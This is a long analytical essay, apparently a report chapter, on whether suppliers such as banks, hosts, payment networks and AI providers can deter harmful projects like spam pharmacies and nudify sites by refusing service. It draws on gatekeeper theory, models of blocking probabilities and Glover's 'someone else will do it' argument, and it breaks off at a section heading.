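# Can service providers deter harmful projects by refusing to help?

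## What refusal by intermediaries is, and what it is meant to achieve

Refusal by intermediaries means opposing a harmful project through its suppliers. The people or companies behind such a project rarely make everything it needs. They buy hosting, banking, insurance, transport and software from firms that have many other customers and can decline to sell. The aim is for enough of these firms to refuse that the project becomes too expensive to continue.

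One online pharmacy shows how many suppliers a single sale can involve. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) followed spam emails to the shops behind them and placed more than 100 orders. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet, a network of hijacked computers, delivered an email advertising Viagra. Its link led to a web address that the registrar REG.RU had registered nine days earlier. A machine in China told the buyer's browser where to find the site, and a machine in Brazil served the pages. The shop traded as Pharmacy Express, a brand of Mailien, a Russian "affiliate programme" (such programmes typically pay spammers a commission of 30 to 50% on the sales they bring in). At checkout the browser moved to a payment portal on a machine in Turkey. The buyer's card issuer then sent the money to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan, which collected Visa payments for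 the shop. Ten days later the tablets arrived from PPW, a supplier in Chennai, India.

In this story, Mailien is the *operator*, meaning the person, company or government that runs the project. REG.RU, the hosts, Azerigazbank, Visa and PPW are *intermediaries*, firms that supply the operator with a good or service but do not run the project. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the online trade in fake nude images, makes much the same distinction between "primary" stakeholders, who make the images or sell the tools, and "secondary" ones, who provide forums, file storage and model hosting. A *refusal* is an intermediary's decision not to supply the operator, or to stop supplying it, because of what the project does. A bank that closes an account over unpaid fees is therefore not making a refusal.

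Suppose Azerigazbank closes the account. Mailien must find another bank, and everything it spends or loses as a result, in money or otherwise, is the *added cost*. *Deterrence* occurs when the added cost leads an operator to give up a project or never start it. An operator will usually try *substitution* first, which means getting the same input from another supplier or making it in-house. Pharmacy Express actually moved to another Azerbaijani bank around 25 January 2011 and kept selling, though Levchenko and colleagues give no reason for the move. *Displacement* is broader and means that the harmful activity continues in another place or form, perhaps under other people. If Mailien had closed and its spammers had gone to work for a rival programme, there would have been displacement without any substitution by the operator, and buyers would have received much the same tablets.

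How easily an operator can replace a supplier that refuses depends on the stage of the chain. A *bottleneck* is a stage with so few suppliers that a few refusals can close it. One supplier's large market share does not by itself make a stage a bottleneck. The registrar NauNet had registered almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains that Levchenko and colleagues examined, but there were roughly 900 accredited registrars at the time, and a domain name could cost under a dollar in bulk. In banking, by contrast, just three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods, and few of the world's thousands of other banks would knowingly take such customers.

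A government provides a *state backstop* when it supplies what private firms refuse to, or compels others to supply it. A government agency running its own project can often expect such help, unlike a spam pharmacy.

### An indirect method

Governments can also act directly against operators. SC Media's *U.S. seizes domains used to publish nonconsensual AI-generated nude images* reports that American authorities seized the domains of CFAKE and SOCFAKE, two sites for fake nude images of women, and that French police arrested a man whom they accuse of being an administrator. He faces up to seven years in prison. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney filed a civil suit against the operators of 16 "nudify" websites, which turn ordinary photographs of people into nudes. By February 2026 he had targeted 22 such sites, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *San Francisco's city attorney sued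 the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*.

If a bank closed Mailien's account, the owners' costs would rise, but they would still want to sell pills and would be exactly as guilty or innocent under Russian or American law as before. The method therefore assumes an operator who weighs costs. Spammers fit that description well. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) starts from the premise that large-scale abusive advertising exists for profit and would make no economic sense without paying customers. Someone who acts from conviction, or an agency that spends public money, may put up with far higher costs before stopping. The economic theory of gatekeepers, the firms whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs, addresses how high the cost must go.

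### Five kinds of added cost

Levchenko and colleagues divide the damage from losing a supplier into the cost of replacing it and the revenue the operator loses in the meantime. Dividing the damage more finely, into price, search, delay, quality and exposure, makes it easier to see what a study has measured and what it has missed. A driver whose insurer declines to renew his policy after two recent crashes faces all five.

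One effect of refusal is a higher *price*. A client turned away by some insurers pays more because the insurer that accepts him charges extra for the risk. Spammers likewise pay a premium to "bulletproof" hosts, companies that ignore complaints. The premium can be small, since Levchenko and colleagues saw bulletproof virtual hosting offered for as little as $30 a month.

The driver also spends several evenings on the telephone before he finds that insurer. This is the burden of *search*, and it grows as fewer suppliers remain willing. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering from the main spam programmes for four months after their study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks was new to the researchers. This suggests that few banks were willing, and that an operator who had run out of them would struggle to find another.

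Refusal causes *delay* while the customer looks for another provider. This hurts a shop more than a motorist whose car sits unused, because a shop that cannot take payment loses sales every day. In 2011, arranging a merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks. Some processors were quicker because they handled the merchant's payments under their own account, but Levchenko and colleagues found none that would set up a merchant in less than five days.

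The new policy may cover less than the old one, perhaps by excluding theft and setting a higher excess. This loss of *quality* is easy to overlook because the operator appears to have replaced what it lost. *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* (Tai, 2026) lists Japanese sites, including Nico Nico and DLSite, that had to stop accepting cards such as Visa and Mastercard. Such a site can still take money, but not from customers who have only a card it no longer accepts.

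The last kind is *exposure*. Every insurer the driver approaches learns about the crashes, and every supplier an operator approaches learns something about the project. McCoy (2016) described how this works in the trade in counterfeit goods. An investigator buys something from the shop to find out which merchant account takes the money, then complains to the card network. Processors that serve counterfeiters have responded by trying to filter out investigators, using ordinary anti-fraud software and blacklists they share with one another. These filters cost money to run and presumably turn away some real customers too.

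Operators can accept more of one of these burdens to reduce another. An operator in a hurry will pay a high price to avoid delay, and one who fears the police may settle for a low-quality supplier who asks no questions. A study that measures only prices will therefore tend to underestimate how much refusals hinder operators.

### Voluntary refusal and its neighbours

A refusal is voluntary when no law orders it, though a contract may leave the firm little choice. Contracts between banks and the card networks, for example, forbade merchants to sell goods that were illegal in the buyer's country. According to Krebs on Security (2012), after a complaint the network warned the merchant's bank. The bank investigated and could contest the complaint, but if it did not, it had to prevent further sales of that kind or face escalating fines. A bank that dropped a spam pharmacy under these rules refused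 voluntarily in this sense, since no statute or court order required it to.

In other cases the law orders the refusal. Levchenko and colleagues point to restrictions that stopped American card issuers from settling certain online gambling payments. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, requires public platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report if the person shown did not consent to its publication. However, laws on intimate images still rarely place duties on technology firms. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) read 63 American state laws that cover AI-made intimate images and found only five that explicitly target technology companies or their products. The great majority address the individuals who make, solicit or spread the images.

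Refusal under public pressure lies between these two. Reddit banned r/deepfakes, its forum for face-swapped pornography, in February 2018 after journalists had exposed it. In 2025, as Ding and colleagues recount, 47 state attorneys general wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and three other payment services, urging them to cut off sellers of fake nudes. The letter was not an order, but payment companies know that attorneys general can sue. The risk of private lawsuits also makes it harder to separate voluntary refusal from compelled refusal. McGrady (2026), in *Court: Visa Must Face Claims of Monetizing CSAM*, reported a federal judge's ruling in July 2026 that Visa must answer allegations that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and its sister sites. If a payment firm drops a customer the week after such a ruling, nobody has ordered it to do so, but its choice is hard to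 call free.

Consumer boycotts and government sanctions resemble refusal by intermediaries but work differently. In a consumer boycott, buyers withdraw, so the operator loses revenue but keeps its supplies. Buyers can also boycott the operator's bank or host, which puts public pressure on an intermediary. Government sanctions forbid everyone within a state's reach to deal with a named person, company or country, and threaten suppliers with penalties if they do. For suppliers, sanctions are the largest-scale form of compelled refusal.

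Much of the best measurement concerns compelled refusal, but it also helps in judging voluntary refusal because the operator faces the same problem. A shop that loses its bank account has to find another bank, whether a regulator or a compliance officer closed the account. The cost of a replacement, the time it takes to find one and the number of operators who give up first depend on the market for the service.

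A law that compels refusal binds every supplier in the jurisdiction at once, whereas a firm that refuses voluntarily leaves its rivals free to take the business. Legal compulsion also often comes with a threat to the project's operator, so a study may attribute to the loss of supply an effect that fear of prosecution produced. For both reasons, compelled refusals should generally show larger effects than voluntary ones, which makes their measured effects a rough upper limit on what voluntary refusal can achieve.

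A legal ban limits harmful projects only where somebody enforces it. The European Union's ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent applies from 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (UA.News, 2026) reports a check by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day. The European Commission wrote to intermediaries that same day, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they had done to keep such apps from spreading, according to *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

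Private firms can also move faster than legislators. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers keep a list of the banks that served spam shops, decline certain payments to those banks, and update the list using a small number of undercover purchases. Issuers could then add a bank to the list faster than a shop could find a new bank.

### Four outcomes

An operator that loses suppliers can end in one of four ways, and the differences between them matter more than whether the refusal "worked".

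*Abandonment*, in which the project stops, is full success. MrDeepFakes, the best-known site for fake pornography of real people, with over 650,000 users, closed in May 2025. Its farewell notice, quoted in NHPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025), gave two causes: a "critical service provider has terminated service permanently", and data loss had made it impossible to continue. The notice didn't name the provider or explain why it left, so it is unclear whether the provider was refusing to help or had left for another reason, such as an unpaid bill.

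*Shrinkage* means that the project survives but becomes smaller or loses some functions. Manga Planet, a lawful publisher of Japanese comics, lost its account with the payment firm Stripe over adult content. It closed its digital platform on 31 March 2026 but kept its print business. It blamed both payment restrictions and "the changing online landscape", so here too the refusal was only part of the cause.

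*Delay* is the outcome in which the project returns at full size after a pause. Its value depends on the project. Losing two weeks matters much more to someone trying to influence an election a week away than to a pharmacy that plans to trade for years.

*Displacement* leaves the amount of harm roughly unchanged. After Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models of real people in April 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, a larger model-sharing site. When Reddit closed r/deepfakes in 2018, many of its members moved to MrDeepFakes. An observer in 2019 would have called the Reddit ban a plain case of displacement, but by 2025 MrDeepFakes had shut down too. A study's conclusion about displacement can therefore depend on how long the follow-up lasts.

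To tell the outcomes apart, we also need some idea of what would have happened without the refusal. The main domain of Clothoff, a leading nudify site, received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025). Combined traffic to ten top sites rose by only 4% in six months. Because one site's traffic can double while the total barely changes, a halving of one site's traffic after a refusal is weak evidence of the refusal's effect.

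### Refusals that hit the wrong target

None of this depends on the refusing firm being right. "Harmful" can only mean harmful in the judgement of the firm that refuses, and losing a bank account can harm a blameless publisher as much as a criminal. FAKKU, which publishes adult manga in English, told its readers that a long-standing payment processor had terminated its account without warning a few weeks before Christmas. The company blamed new AI compliance systems and "a fundamental misunderstanding of what anime and manga actually are". Even spammers offer a defence. Levchenko and colleagues report a common view among them that their goods meet a real need in the West, and that Western governments pursue them mainly to protect Western manufacturers. Evidence that refusals stop projects is therefore also evidence of what mistaken refusals can do, which is a matter for the law on when firms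 may refuse service.

### The supply chain of an AI service

An AI service depends on a similar chain, with six main stages. The first is *chips*, the specialised processors that developers use to train and run their systems. *Cloud* companies rent out computing power and host websites. A developer supplies the *model*, the trained system that produces the text or images. The developer can either offer the model as a service, and keep the ability to switch it off, or release it as an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without permission. The *application* is the website or app through which people use the model. *App stores* distribute apps, and *payment* firms collect the money. Ding and colleagues map the trade in fake nudes in more detail, with eleven categories that include search engines and advertising platforms but not chips.

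Mainstream companies provide services at most points in this chain. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (2025), examined 85 nudify websites and found signs that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, while Google's sign-on service worked on 53. Some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo or Telegram, sometimes through a go-between called Luxury Fintech. In early 2026, Morgan, Farid and Nightingale studied 38 sites devoted to such images. Cloudflare was the most common hosting provider they identified and Proton Mail the most common email provider, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) also describes the technical infrastructure as concentrated.

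Concentration of this sort gives a few firms the chance to refuse, but it does not prove that they control a bottleneck. Hosting is especially doubtful, because Levchenko and colleagues counted thousands of alternatives in the spam study. Users can also get around restrictions at the application stage. When X limited its Grok chatbot's image generation to paying subscribers in January 2026, journalists found that other users could still reach the same model through Grok's own website and app. Open-weight models are the hardest case, because an operator who has already downloaded one no longer needs anything from its developer.

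## When refusals should raise costs enough: the economic theory

Even if every mainstream host and bank refused a project, the operator might find another supplier, pay more or do the work itself. Whether it would give up depends on how many willing suppliers remain, what they charge and how much the operator stands to gain. Legal scholars and economists have studied these questions since the 1980s, mostly in relation to accountants, tax havens and trade sanctions.

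### Kraakman's gatekeepers

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they might be able to prevent but neither commit nor mainly profit from. He focused on "gatekeepers", private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. He wrote about financial and other white-collar wrongdoing. For example, a company that wants to sell shares using false accounts needs an accountant to sign them. If no accountant will sign, the fraud fails before it reaches an investor.

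Gatekeepers can play several roles in his account. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, while a bouncer turns away customers who fail a simple test. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and can watch and influence what the client does. A bank that closes a pharmacy's account acts as a bouncer. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can act more like a chaperone, since it can see what customers ask the model to do.

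Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied to the internet Kraakman's four conditions for compelling gatekeepers to refuse:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever alternatives the market offers.
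4. Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, because a gatekeeper that checks everyone creates friction with its honest customers.

Penalties often fail because the wrongdoer cannot pay. Kraakman (1998) explained in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, that people with few assets have too little reason to take care, since they will never pay for all the damage they do. An anonymous spammer abroad has even less to fear from a fine, because nobody can find him to collect it.

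Kraakman was writing about legal duties, so he treated a lack of private incentives as a reason to bring in the law. Voluntary refusal fails without those incentives, because nothing else will make the firm act. Scholars disagree about how strong they are. Cohen-Almagor (2017), in *The Role of Internet Intermediaries in Tackling Terrorism Online*, argued that responsible gatekeeping is good for business. American courts and legislatures likewise supposed that market incentives would lead platforms to police bad actors, though Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, call that belief speculation. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, noted that gatekeepers also have an incentive not to refuse, because they depend financially on the clients whose conduct they must monitor. This incentive is presumably weaker for a card network, which loses little by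 dropping one pharmacy, than for an auditor with a few large clients.

The law can also weaken a firm's incentives by accident. Zittrain recounts that in 1991 a court cleared the online service CompuServe of liability for a defamatory newsletter, mistakenly believing that CompuServe could not screen what its users uploaded. In 1995 a New York court treated its rival Prodigy more harshly because Prodigy did screen messages and so resembled a publisher. Until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling the following year, online services had a legal reason not to screen what their users posted.

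The third condition, which includes the clause about market alternatives, matters most here. *The New Gatekeepers* uses Facebook to illustrate the problem. American regulators ordered Facebook to hire an outside auditor of its privacy practices. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to sign off on Facebook's reports, but Facebook could then hire someone else. *The New Gatekeepers* argues that a crucial business partner has more power because losing one can be devastating.

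### When refusals block a project

Suppose an operator expects a benefit B from a project that would ordinarily cost C, and refusals add a further cost A. The operator goes ahead if

B > C + A.

The difference B − C is the operator's *margin*. The operator will give up only if refusals cost it at least that much. A shop that takes in $50,000 a month and spends $40,000 has a margin of $10,000. If refusals cost it $4,000 a month, its owners earn less but stay in business.

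In the extreme case, every supplier at some stage refuses and no price will buy the input. Refusals then *block* the project. To see how likely this is, suppose that each stage has n suppliers and that each supplier refuses with probability r, independently of the others. All n refuse with probability rⁿ, so at least one is willing with probability 1 − rⁿ. A project with k such stages needs a willing supplier at every one of them, and the chance of finding them all is (1 − rⁿ)ᵏ. Refusals therefore block the project with probability

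1 − (1 − rⁿ)ᵏ.

An online shop might need a domain name, hosting, payment and delivery, with ten possible suppliers for each. If each supplier refuses with probability 80%, the chance that all ten suppliers of a given service refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Lacking any one service is enough to block the shop, so refusals block it in about 37% of cases. If the refusal rate rises to 95%, all ten suppliers of a given service refuse about 60% of the time, and the shop is blocked in about 97% of cases. If the rate stays at 80% but each service has only three suppliers, the shop is blocked in about 94% of cases.

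| Share of suppliers that refuse | 3 suppliers per stage | 10 suppliers per stage | 30 suppliers per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| 80% | 94% | 37% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 82% | 16% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 97% | 62% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.5% |

*Probability that refusals block a project with four stages.*

The average number of willing suppliers per stage explains most of this pattern. If ten suppliers each refuse 80% of the time, an average of two are willing. If ten each refuse 95% of the time, the average is 0.5, and if three each refuse 80% of the time, it is 0.6. When the average is one, refusals block roughly four projects in five, because at least one of the four stages will probably have no willing supplier.

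In a crowded market, a campaign can persuade most suppliers to refuse and still have almost no effect. With thirty suppliers per stage, raising the refusal rate from 50% to 80% barely changes the operator's chances, but raising it from 90% to 99% nearly always stops the project. Later refusals may therefore work even if early ones fail.

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger found a similar pattern in how dominant countries use trade and finance to coerce others. They estimate that American power relies on financial services and Chinese power on manufacturing, and that such power grows disproportionately as a country nears control of an input's entire supply. A threatened country can therefore become much more secure by adding a few alternative suppliers in key sectors. Similarly, one more willing bank can greatly help a spam pharmacy.

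Real supply chains also have more suppliers at some stages than at others. Suppose three of the shop's stages have thirty suppliers each and the fourth has three. If each supplier refuses with 80% probability, the shop is blocked about 51% of the time, almost always because all three suppliers at the fourth stage refuse. In the spam study, each of the roughly 900 registrars would have had to refuse with a probability above 99.9% to give even odds of closing that stage. A campaign with limited resources should therefore start with the banks.

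*Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, argues that whoever controls a vital channel from abroad holds a chokepoint only if there is no other channel. That is right for a supplier acting alone, but three suppliers who all refuse block a stage of the supply chain as firmly as one. In AI, private suppliers can't block some of the narrowest stages by refusing. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers the industry's supply-chain chokepoints, upstream supply is concentrated in countries that have a near-monopoly over refining and exercise their power through export licences.

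The formula assumes that the project fails if any one input is missing. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) attributes the harm from a trade cut-off to this kind of dependence, which economists call complementarity, and to the difficulty buyers and sellers have in replacing each other. A web shop cannot trade without an address, even if a domain name costs only a dollar. This counts against the view of some economists that the loss depends on how much the victim spends on the input. The shop is protected because it can easily buy another domain. If an operator can manage without an input, refusing to supply it shrinks the project but does not block it. For example, a website can survive without card payments if some customers pay in other ways.

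The same model helps explain why large suppliers lose little by refusing a customer. *Economic Power in International Trade* estimates that a break in trade between Russia and Belarus would cost Belarus over a tenth of its economic activity and Russia 0.6% or less. The imbalance between a payment company and a small shop that uses it is at least as large.

### Suppliers that move together

Firms seldom decide independently. Banks follow the same card-network rules, processors share blacklists, and hosts read the same newspaper exposés. The effect of this correlation depends on where in the chain it occurs.

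Suppose the ten suppliers at each stage always make the same choice, with an 80% chance of refusing, while the four stages still decide separately. The chance that a given stage closes rises from 11% to 80%, and the chance of blocking the shop rises from 37% to 99.8%. Agreement among rivals has such a large effect because a single dissenter can no longer keep a stage open.

If all forty suppliers across the four stages make the same decision, however, the chance of blocking the shop is just 80%. That is far better than 37%, but worse than the 94% that three independent suppliers per stage would achieve. The operator needs a supplier at every stage, so if suppliers at different stages decide separately, the hosts may still refuse an operator that the banks have accepted. That possibility disappears when all suppliers follow the same judgement.

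Suppliers can also make one another less likely to refuse. Tuch lists the interaction of several gatekeepers on one transaction among the recognised flaws of gatekeeper liability. One danger is that each leaves the checking to the others. People also seem to refuse less often when they believe somebody else would supply the service anyway, so the refusal rate may fall as the number of suppliers grows. If ten suppliers per stage refuse only 60% of the time because each knows about the other nine, the chance of blocking the shop drops to about 2%. Crowded markets would then be even harder to close than the table shows.

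### The willing supplier's premium

A project that refusals fail to block may still face high prices, because a sole willing supplier can charge a *premium* above its ordinary price when the customer has nowhere else to go. With ten suppliers and an 80% refusal rate, a stage has exactly one willing supplier about 27% of the time. Over four stages, there is about a 48% chance that the shop can obtain everything it needs but must buy from at least one sole supplier. This is more likely than being unable to proceed at all.

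A supplier cannot charge a premium larger than the operator's margin without losing the customer. If the shop's bank knows that the margin is $10,000 a month, it will charge a premium slightly below that. The shop stays open, but its owners earn almost nothing, and the refusals have shifted the profit to the least scrupulous firm in the market without stopping any sales. A supplier that has to quote everyone the same price deters more operators, because that price drives out every operator whose margin is too small to cover it.

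When a customer depends on two suppliers and can't replace either, their combined prices can put it out of business even though both would rather keep it. Suppose only one bank and one host are willing to serve the shop, and each charges a $6,000 premium. The total of $12,000 exceeds the shop's margin, so it closes. Both suppliers would have earned more if each had charged $4,500, but neither controls the other's price.

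A premium also gives the last suppliers a reason to hold out. *Fighting multiple tax havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2012) showed this in a model of competition among countries that help foreigners avoid tax. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had set out to make such havens change their practices. In the model, each haven that closes leaves less competition for the rest, so their business becomes more profitable and they become harder to persuade to give it up. The process may stop before every haven has closed. The paper concludes that tackling havens one after another costs more than a single "big bang" agreement that covers them all. Real havens did comply at different times. *Tax havens compliance with international standards* (2016), which also uses game theory to explain the timing, lists Andorra, Liechtenstein and Switzerland among those that complied relatively late.

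The same problem arises when hosts or banks drop a customer one at a time. Each refusal makes it more profitable for the remaining firms to keep serving the customer, and the last firm providing the service has the most to gain by continuing. A joint announcement by all the suppliers would avoid this, as would a card network rule that binds every bank at once.

High premiums also attract new suppliers. Suppose running a specialised payment processor costs $60,000 a month. If 100 shops need one, a newcomer that serves them all can cover its costs by charging each shop a $600 premium. If only five shops need one, the premium would have to be $12,000, which is more than a shop with a $10,000 margin can pay, so nobody enters. Refusals should therefore have more lasting effects on rare projects than on common ones. In a large market, the price may jump at first and then fall as new suppliers arrive,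 much as a sudden shortage of chemical ingredients can temporarily raise the price of an illegal drug. The bulletproof hosts that charged spammers as little as $30 a month could spread their costs over many customers.

### Making the input in-house

An operator can also make an input instead of buying it. This limits how much refusals can add to its costs, because no operator will pay a supplier more than it would spend making the input itself. If ordinary hosting costs $500 a month and running its own servers would cost the shop $3,000, refusals by every hosting company can add at most $2,500 a month, apart from the losses while the shop gets its servers running. When an operator can make the input itself, refusal by every supplier raises its costs but doesn't block it.

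The ceiling is much higher for some services than for others. A shop can run its own server, but it cannot build its own Visa, because a card network's value lies in the millions of people who already carry the card. Technical change can also lower the ceiling suddenly. Zittrain describes how peer-to-peer software let people exchange copyrighted files directly, without a central website that anyone could shut down. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed such software, but the decision had no practical effect on how people distributed and used it. An open-weight model similarly lowers the ceiling for AI to the cost of running the model on rented or purchased chips.

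An operator that brings a service in-house usually becomes dependent on suppliers further up the chain instead. The shop with its own servers still needs an internet connection and electricity. Even ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, depends on specialised suppliers of optics and lasers (*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, 2026). Replacing one supplier may therefore expose an operator to refusals by several others.

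According to the same work, a chokepoint's power also depends on switching costs, inventories, how long a customer needs to approve a new supplier and how long it takes to build new capacity. A cut-off can therefore do great damage in its first months but little after two years. Refusers who want lasting deterrence need to withhold an input that stays expensive to replace, but one that is merely slow to replace can be enough to disrupt a project at a critical moment.

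### Inputs bought once and inputs needed continuously

A supplier of something that the operator buys once has only one chance to refuse. After the operator has the chips in its building or the open-weight model on its disk, the supplier can no longer withhold them. But the operator needs hosting, payment processing and insurance every month, so those providers can reconsider every month.

Small risks add up over a long project. Suppose each of a shop's four suppliers has an independent 2% chance per month of dropping it. After two years, the chance that any given supplier remains is about 62%, but the chance that all four remain is only about 14%. The shop will probably survive each loss if replacements are plentiful, but each one brings search costs and delay, which the buyer of a one-off input faces at most once.

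Operators can prepare for refusals by stockpiling, which turns a continuous need into something closer to a single purchase. This works for drugs and spare parts but not for payment processing. They can also keep a second bank account open in case the first one closes. *Hosting is not capturing* observes that diversification makes whole economies more resilient but adds redundancy and reduces efficiency. Similarly, a shop that pays for two banks when it needs only one has an extra cost before anyone has refused it.

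Suppliers can also change the kind of input they sell. Zittrain predicted in 2006 that people harmed by peer-to-peer software would press programmers to keep the ability to recall or modify their software after a user misused it. An AI developer that offers its model only as a service already has this ability.

### How much operators can bear

How many projects an added cost stops depends on the operators' margins, and the average margin is a poor guide. For example, three markets could each have 100 operators whose margins average $10,000 a month. In the first, margins are spread evenly between $8,000 and $12,000. In the second, they are spread evenly between zero and $20,000. In the third, 80 small operators have margins of $2,500 and 20 large ones have margins of $40,000.

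| Added cost per month | Similar margins | Wide spread | Many small, few large |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| $6,000 | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| $12,000 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| $30,000 | 100 | 100 | 80 |

*Number of operators, out of 100, that give up.*

An added cost of $6,000 a month deters 80 operators in the market with many small operators, but none in the market where operators have similar margins. If the added cost doubles to $12,000, the market with similar margins collapses, while the 20 large operators in the other market carry on. Researchers who measure the effect of one added cost in one market therefore learn little about the effect of a higher cost, or of the same cost in a different market.

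The share of operators driven out can also overstate the reduction in harm. The 80 small operators are four-fifths of the operators in their market but earn only a fifth of its total profit. If harm is roughly proportional to profit, driving them out removes about a fifth of the harm, and possibly less, since some of their customers will move to the 20 that remain.

Who gives up also depends on whether the added cost is fixed or a share of sales. A fixed monthly sum hurts small operators most, while a processor that takes an extra 10% of sales drives out operators of any size whose profit margin is below 10%. Operators may also pass part of the cost on. The spam programmes that paid spammers commissions of 30 to 50% could have cut those commissions before accepting lower profits themselves, although some spammers might then have left for a rival.

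Raising the price of hosting or insurance will not stop a political movement or a government agency that is ready to pay almost anything. To block such a project outright, providers have to withhold something it cannot produce itself, or can produce only very slowly. Even then, the project can proceed if a state steps in to replace what was withheld. The model therefore predicts that refusal works best against small commercial operators and worst against states, even when both depend on the same suppliers.

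Timing matters for all of them, because an operator that has already built its project can't recover the money by stopping. Imagine a site that costs $30,000 to build and will then earn $40,000 over its life, after running costs. If its founder expects refusals to cost him $15,000, he never starts, because the site would lose $5,000 overall. If the refusals come as a surprise after he has spent the $30,000, he can still collect $25,000 by carrying on. A refusal policy that suppliers announce in advance and visibly enforce can therefore deter projects that the same refusals would not stop once they were built. Studies of existing sites after a cut-off will tend to miss this part of the effect, because projects that never began leave few traces.

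## Experiments: do intermediaries refuse when they could?

The chance of blocking a project depends heavily on how many of its suppliers refuse, a number that economic theory takes as given. Some researchers have studied refusal in the laboratory by offering people money to do harm and varying whether someone else could do it instead. Others have written to real companies, posing as customers who look suspicious, and counted the replies.

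### "If I don't, someone else will"

A bank employee who has doubts about a customer can usually reflect that a rival bank will take the business anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 essay, later translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons, although he thinks it would be better if his country did no such research. Step by step, the scientist's reasoning is roughly this:

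1. Whether I should do something depends on the difference it makes to what happens.
2. If I turn this job down, someone equally competent will take it.
3. The research will therefore go ahead just the same, whatever I decide.
4. Turning the job down would do no good, so I may as well have the salary.

Glover notes that people defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. The argument would also excuse a hired killer, since someone else will always take the job. Most people conclude that the argument must be wrong, but Glover thought it very hard to refute, especially for anyone who judges actions by their consequences, as he does in the essay.

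Glover draws on the philosopher David Lyons to reject the obvious objection, "What if everyone did the same?" To be fair to the scientist's actual situation, the question should be what would happen if everyone took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it. In that case, the research would go on as before. Leaving the other candidates out of the question changes the answer, but ignoring what others will do can be disastrous. For example, a country that disarms because universal disarmament would be good may be the only one that does.

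Glover's main reply is that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the research would go ahead without him, because the scientist's choice has other effects. If he declines, he can look for more useful work. Colleagues who respect him may think less of weapons research, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover pays particular attention to "spirals", in which each person's choice influences the next person's. In a run on a currency, for example, falling demand weakens confidence, which reduces demand further. A bank that publicly drops a spam pharmacy might similarly make it harder for other banks to justify keeping one.

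These effects are not always large enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job prospects might do more good by taking the post, and Glover accepts the excuse in that case. He rejects the alternative he takes from Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world but not through me, because keeping one's own hands clean will probably harm other people. Bernard Williams had argued that someone who treats his deepest moral feelings as mere squeamishness loses his integrity. Glover answered that a person can examine such a feeling, find that it conflicts with his other feelings and set it aside without losing his integrity. An intermediary that reasons like Glover may stop refusing once it is sure that a rival will step in and that nobody is watching, whereas one that follows Solzhenitsyn would still refuse.

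Another of Glover's examples suggests that even a replaceable supplier makes some difference. A hundred bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later they return with guilty consciences, so each takes one bean from every bowl instead. This time no bandit noticeably harms any villager, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small. An election is different because one vote changes nothing unless it tips the result.

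Refusals resemble both cases. Blocking a project is all or nothing, like winning an election, but the burden of searching for a provider grows gradually as more of them refuse. If 80% of banks refuse, a pharmacy has to approach about five on average before it finds a willing one, and if 90% refuse, about ten. The third step of the scientist's argument is therefore often false for intermediaries. The pharmacy may well find another bank, but later and perhaps on worse terms.

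### Sharing the decision with seven others

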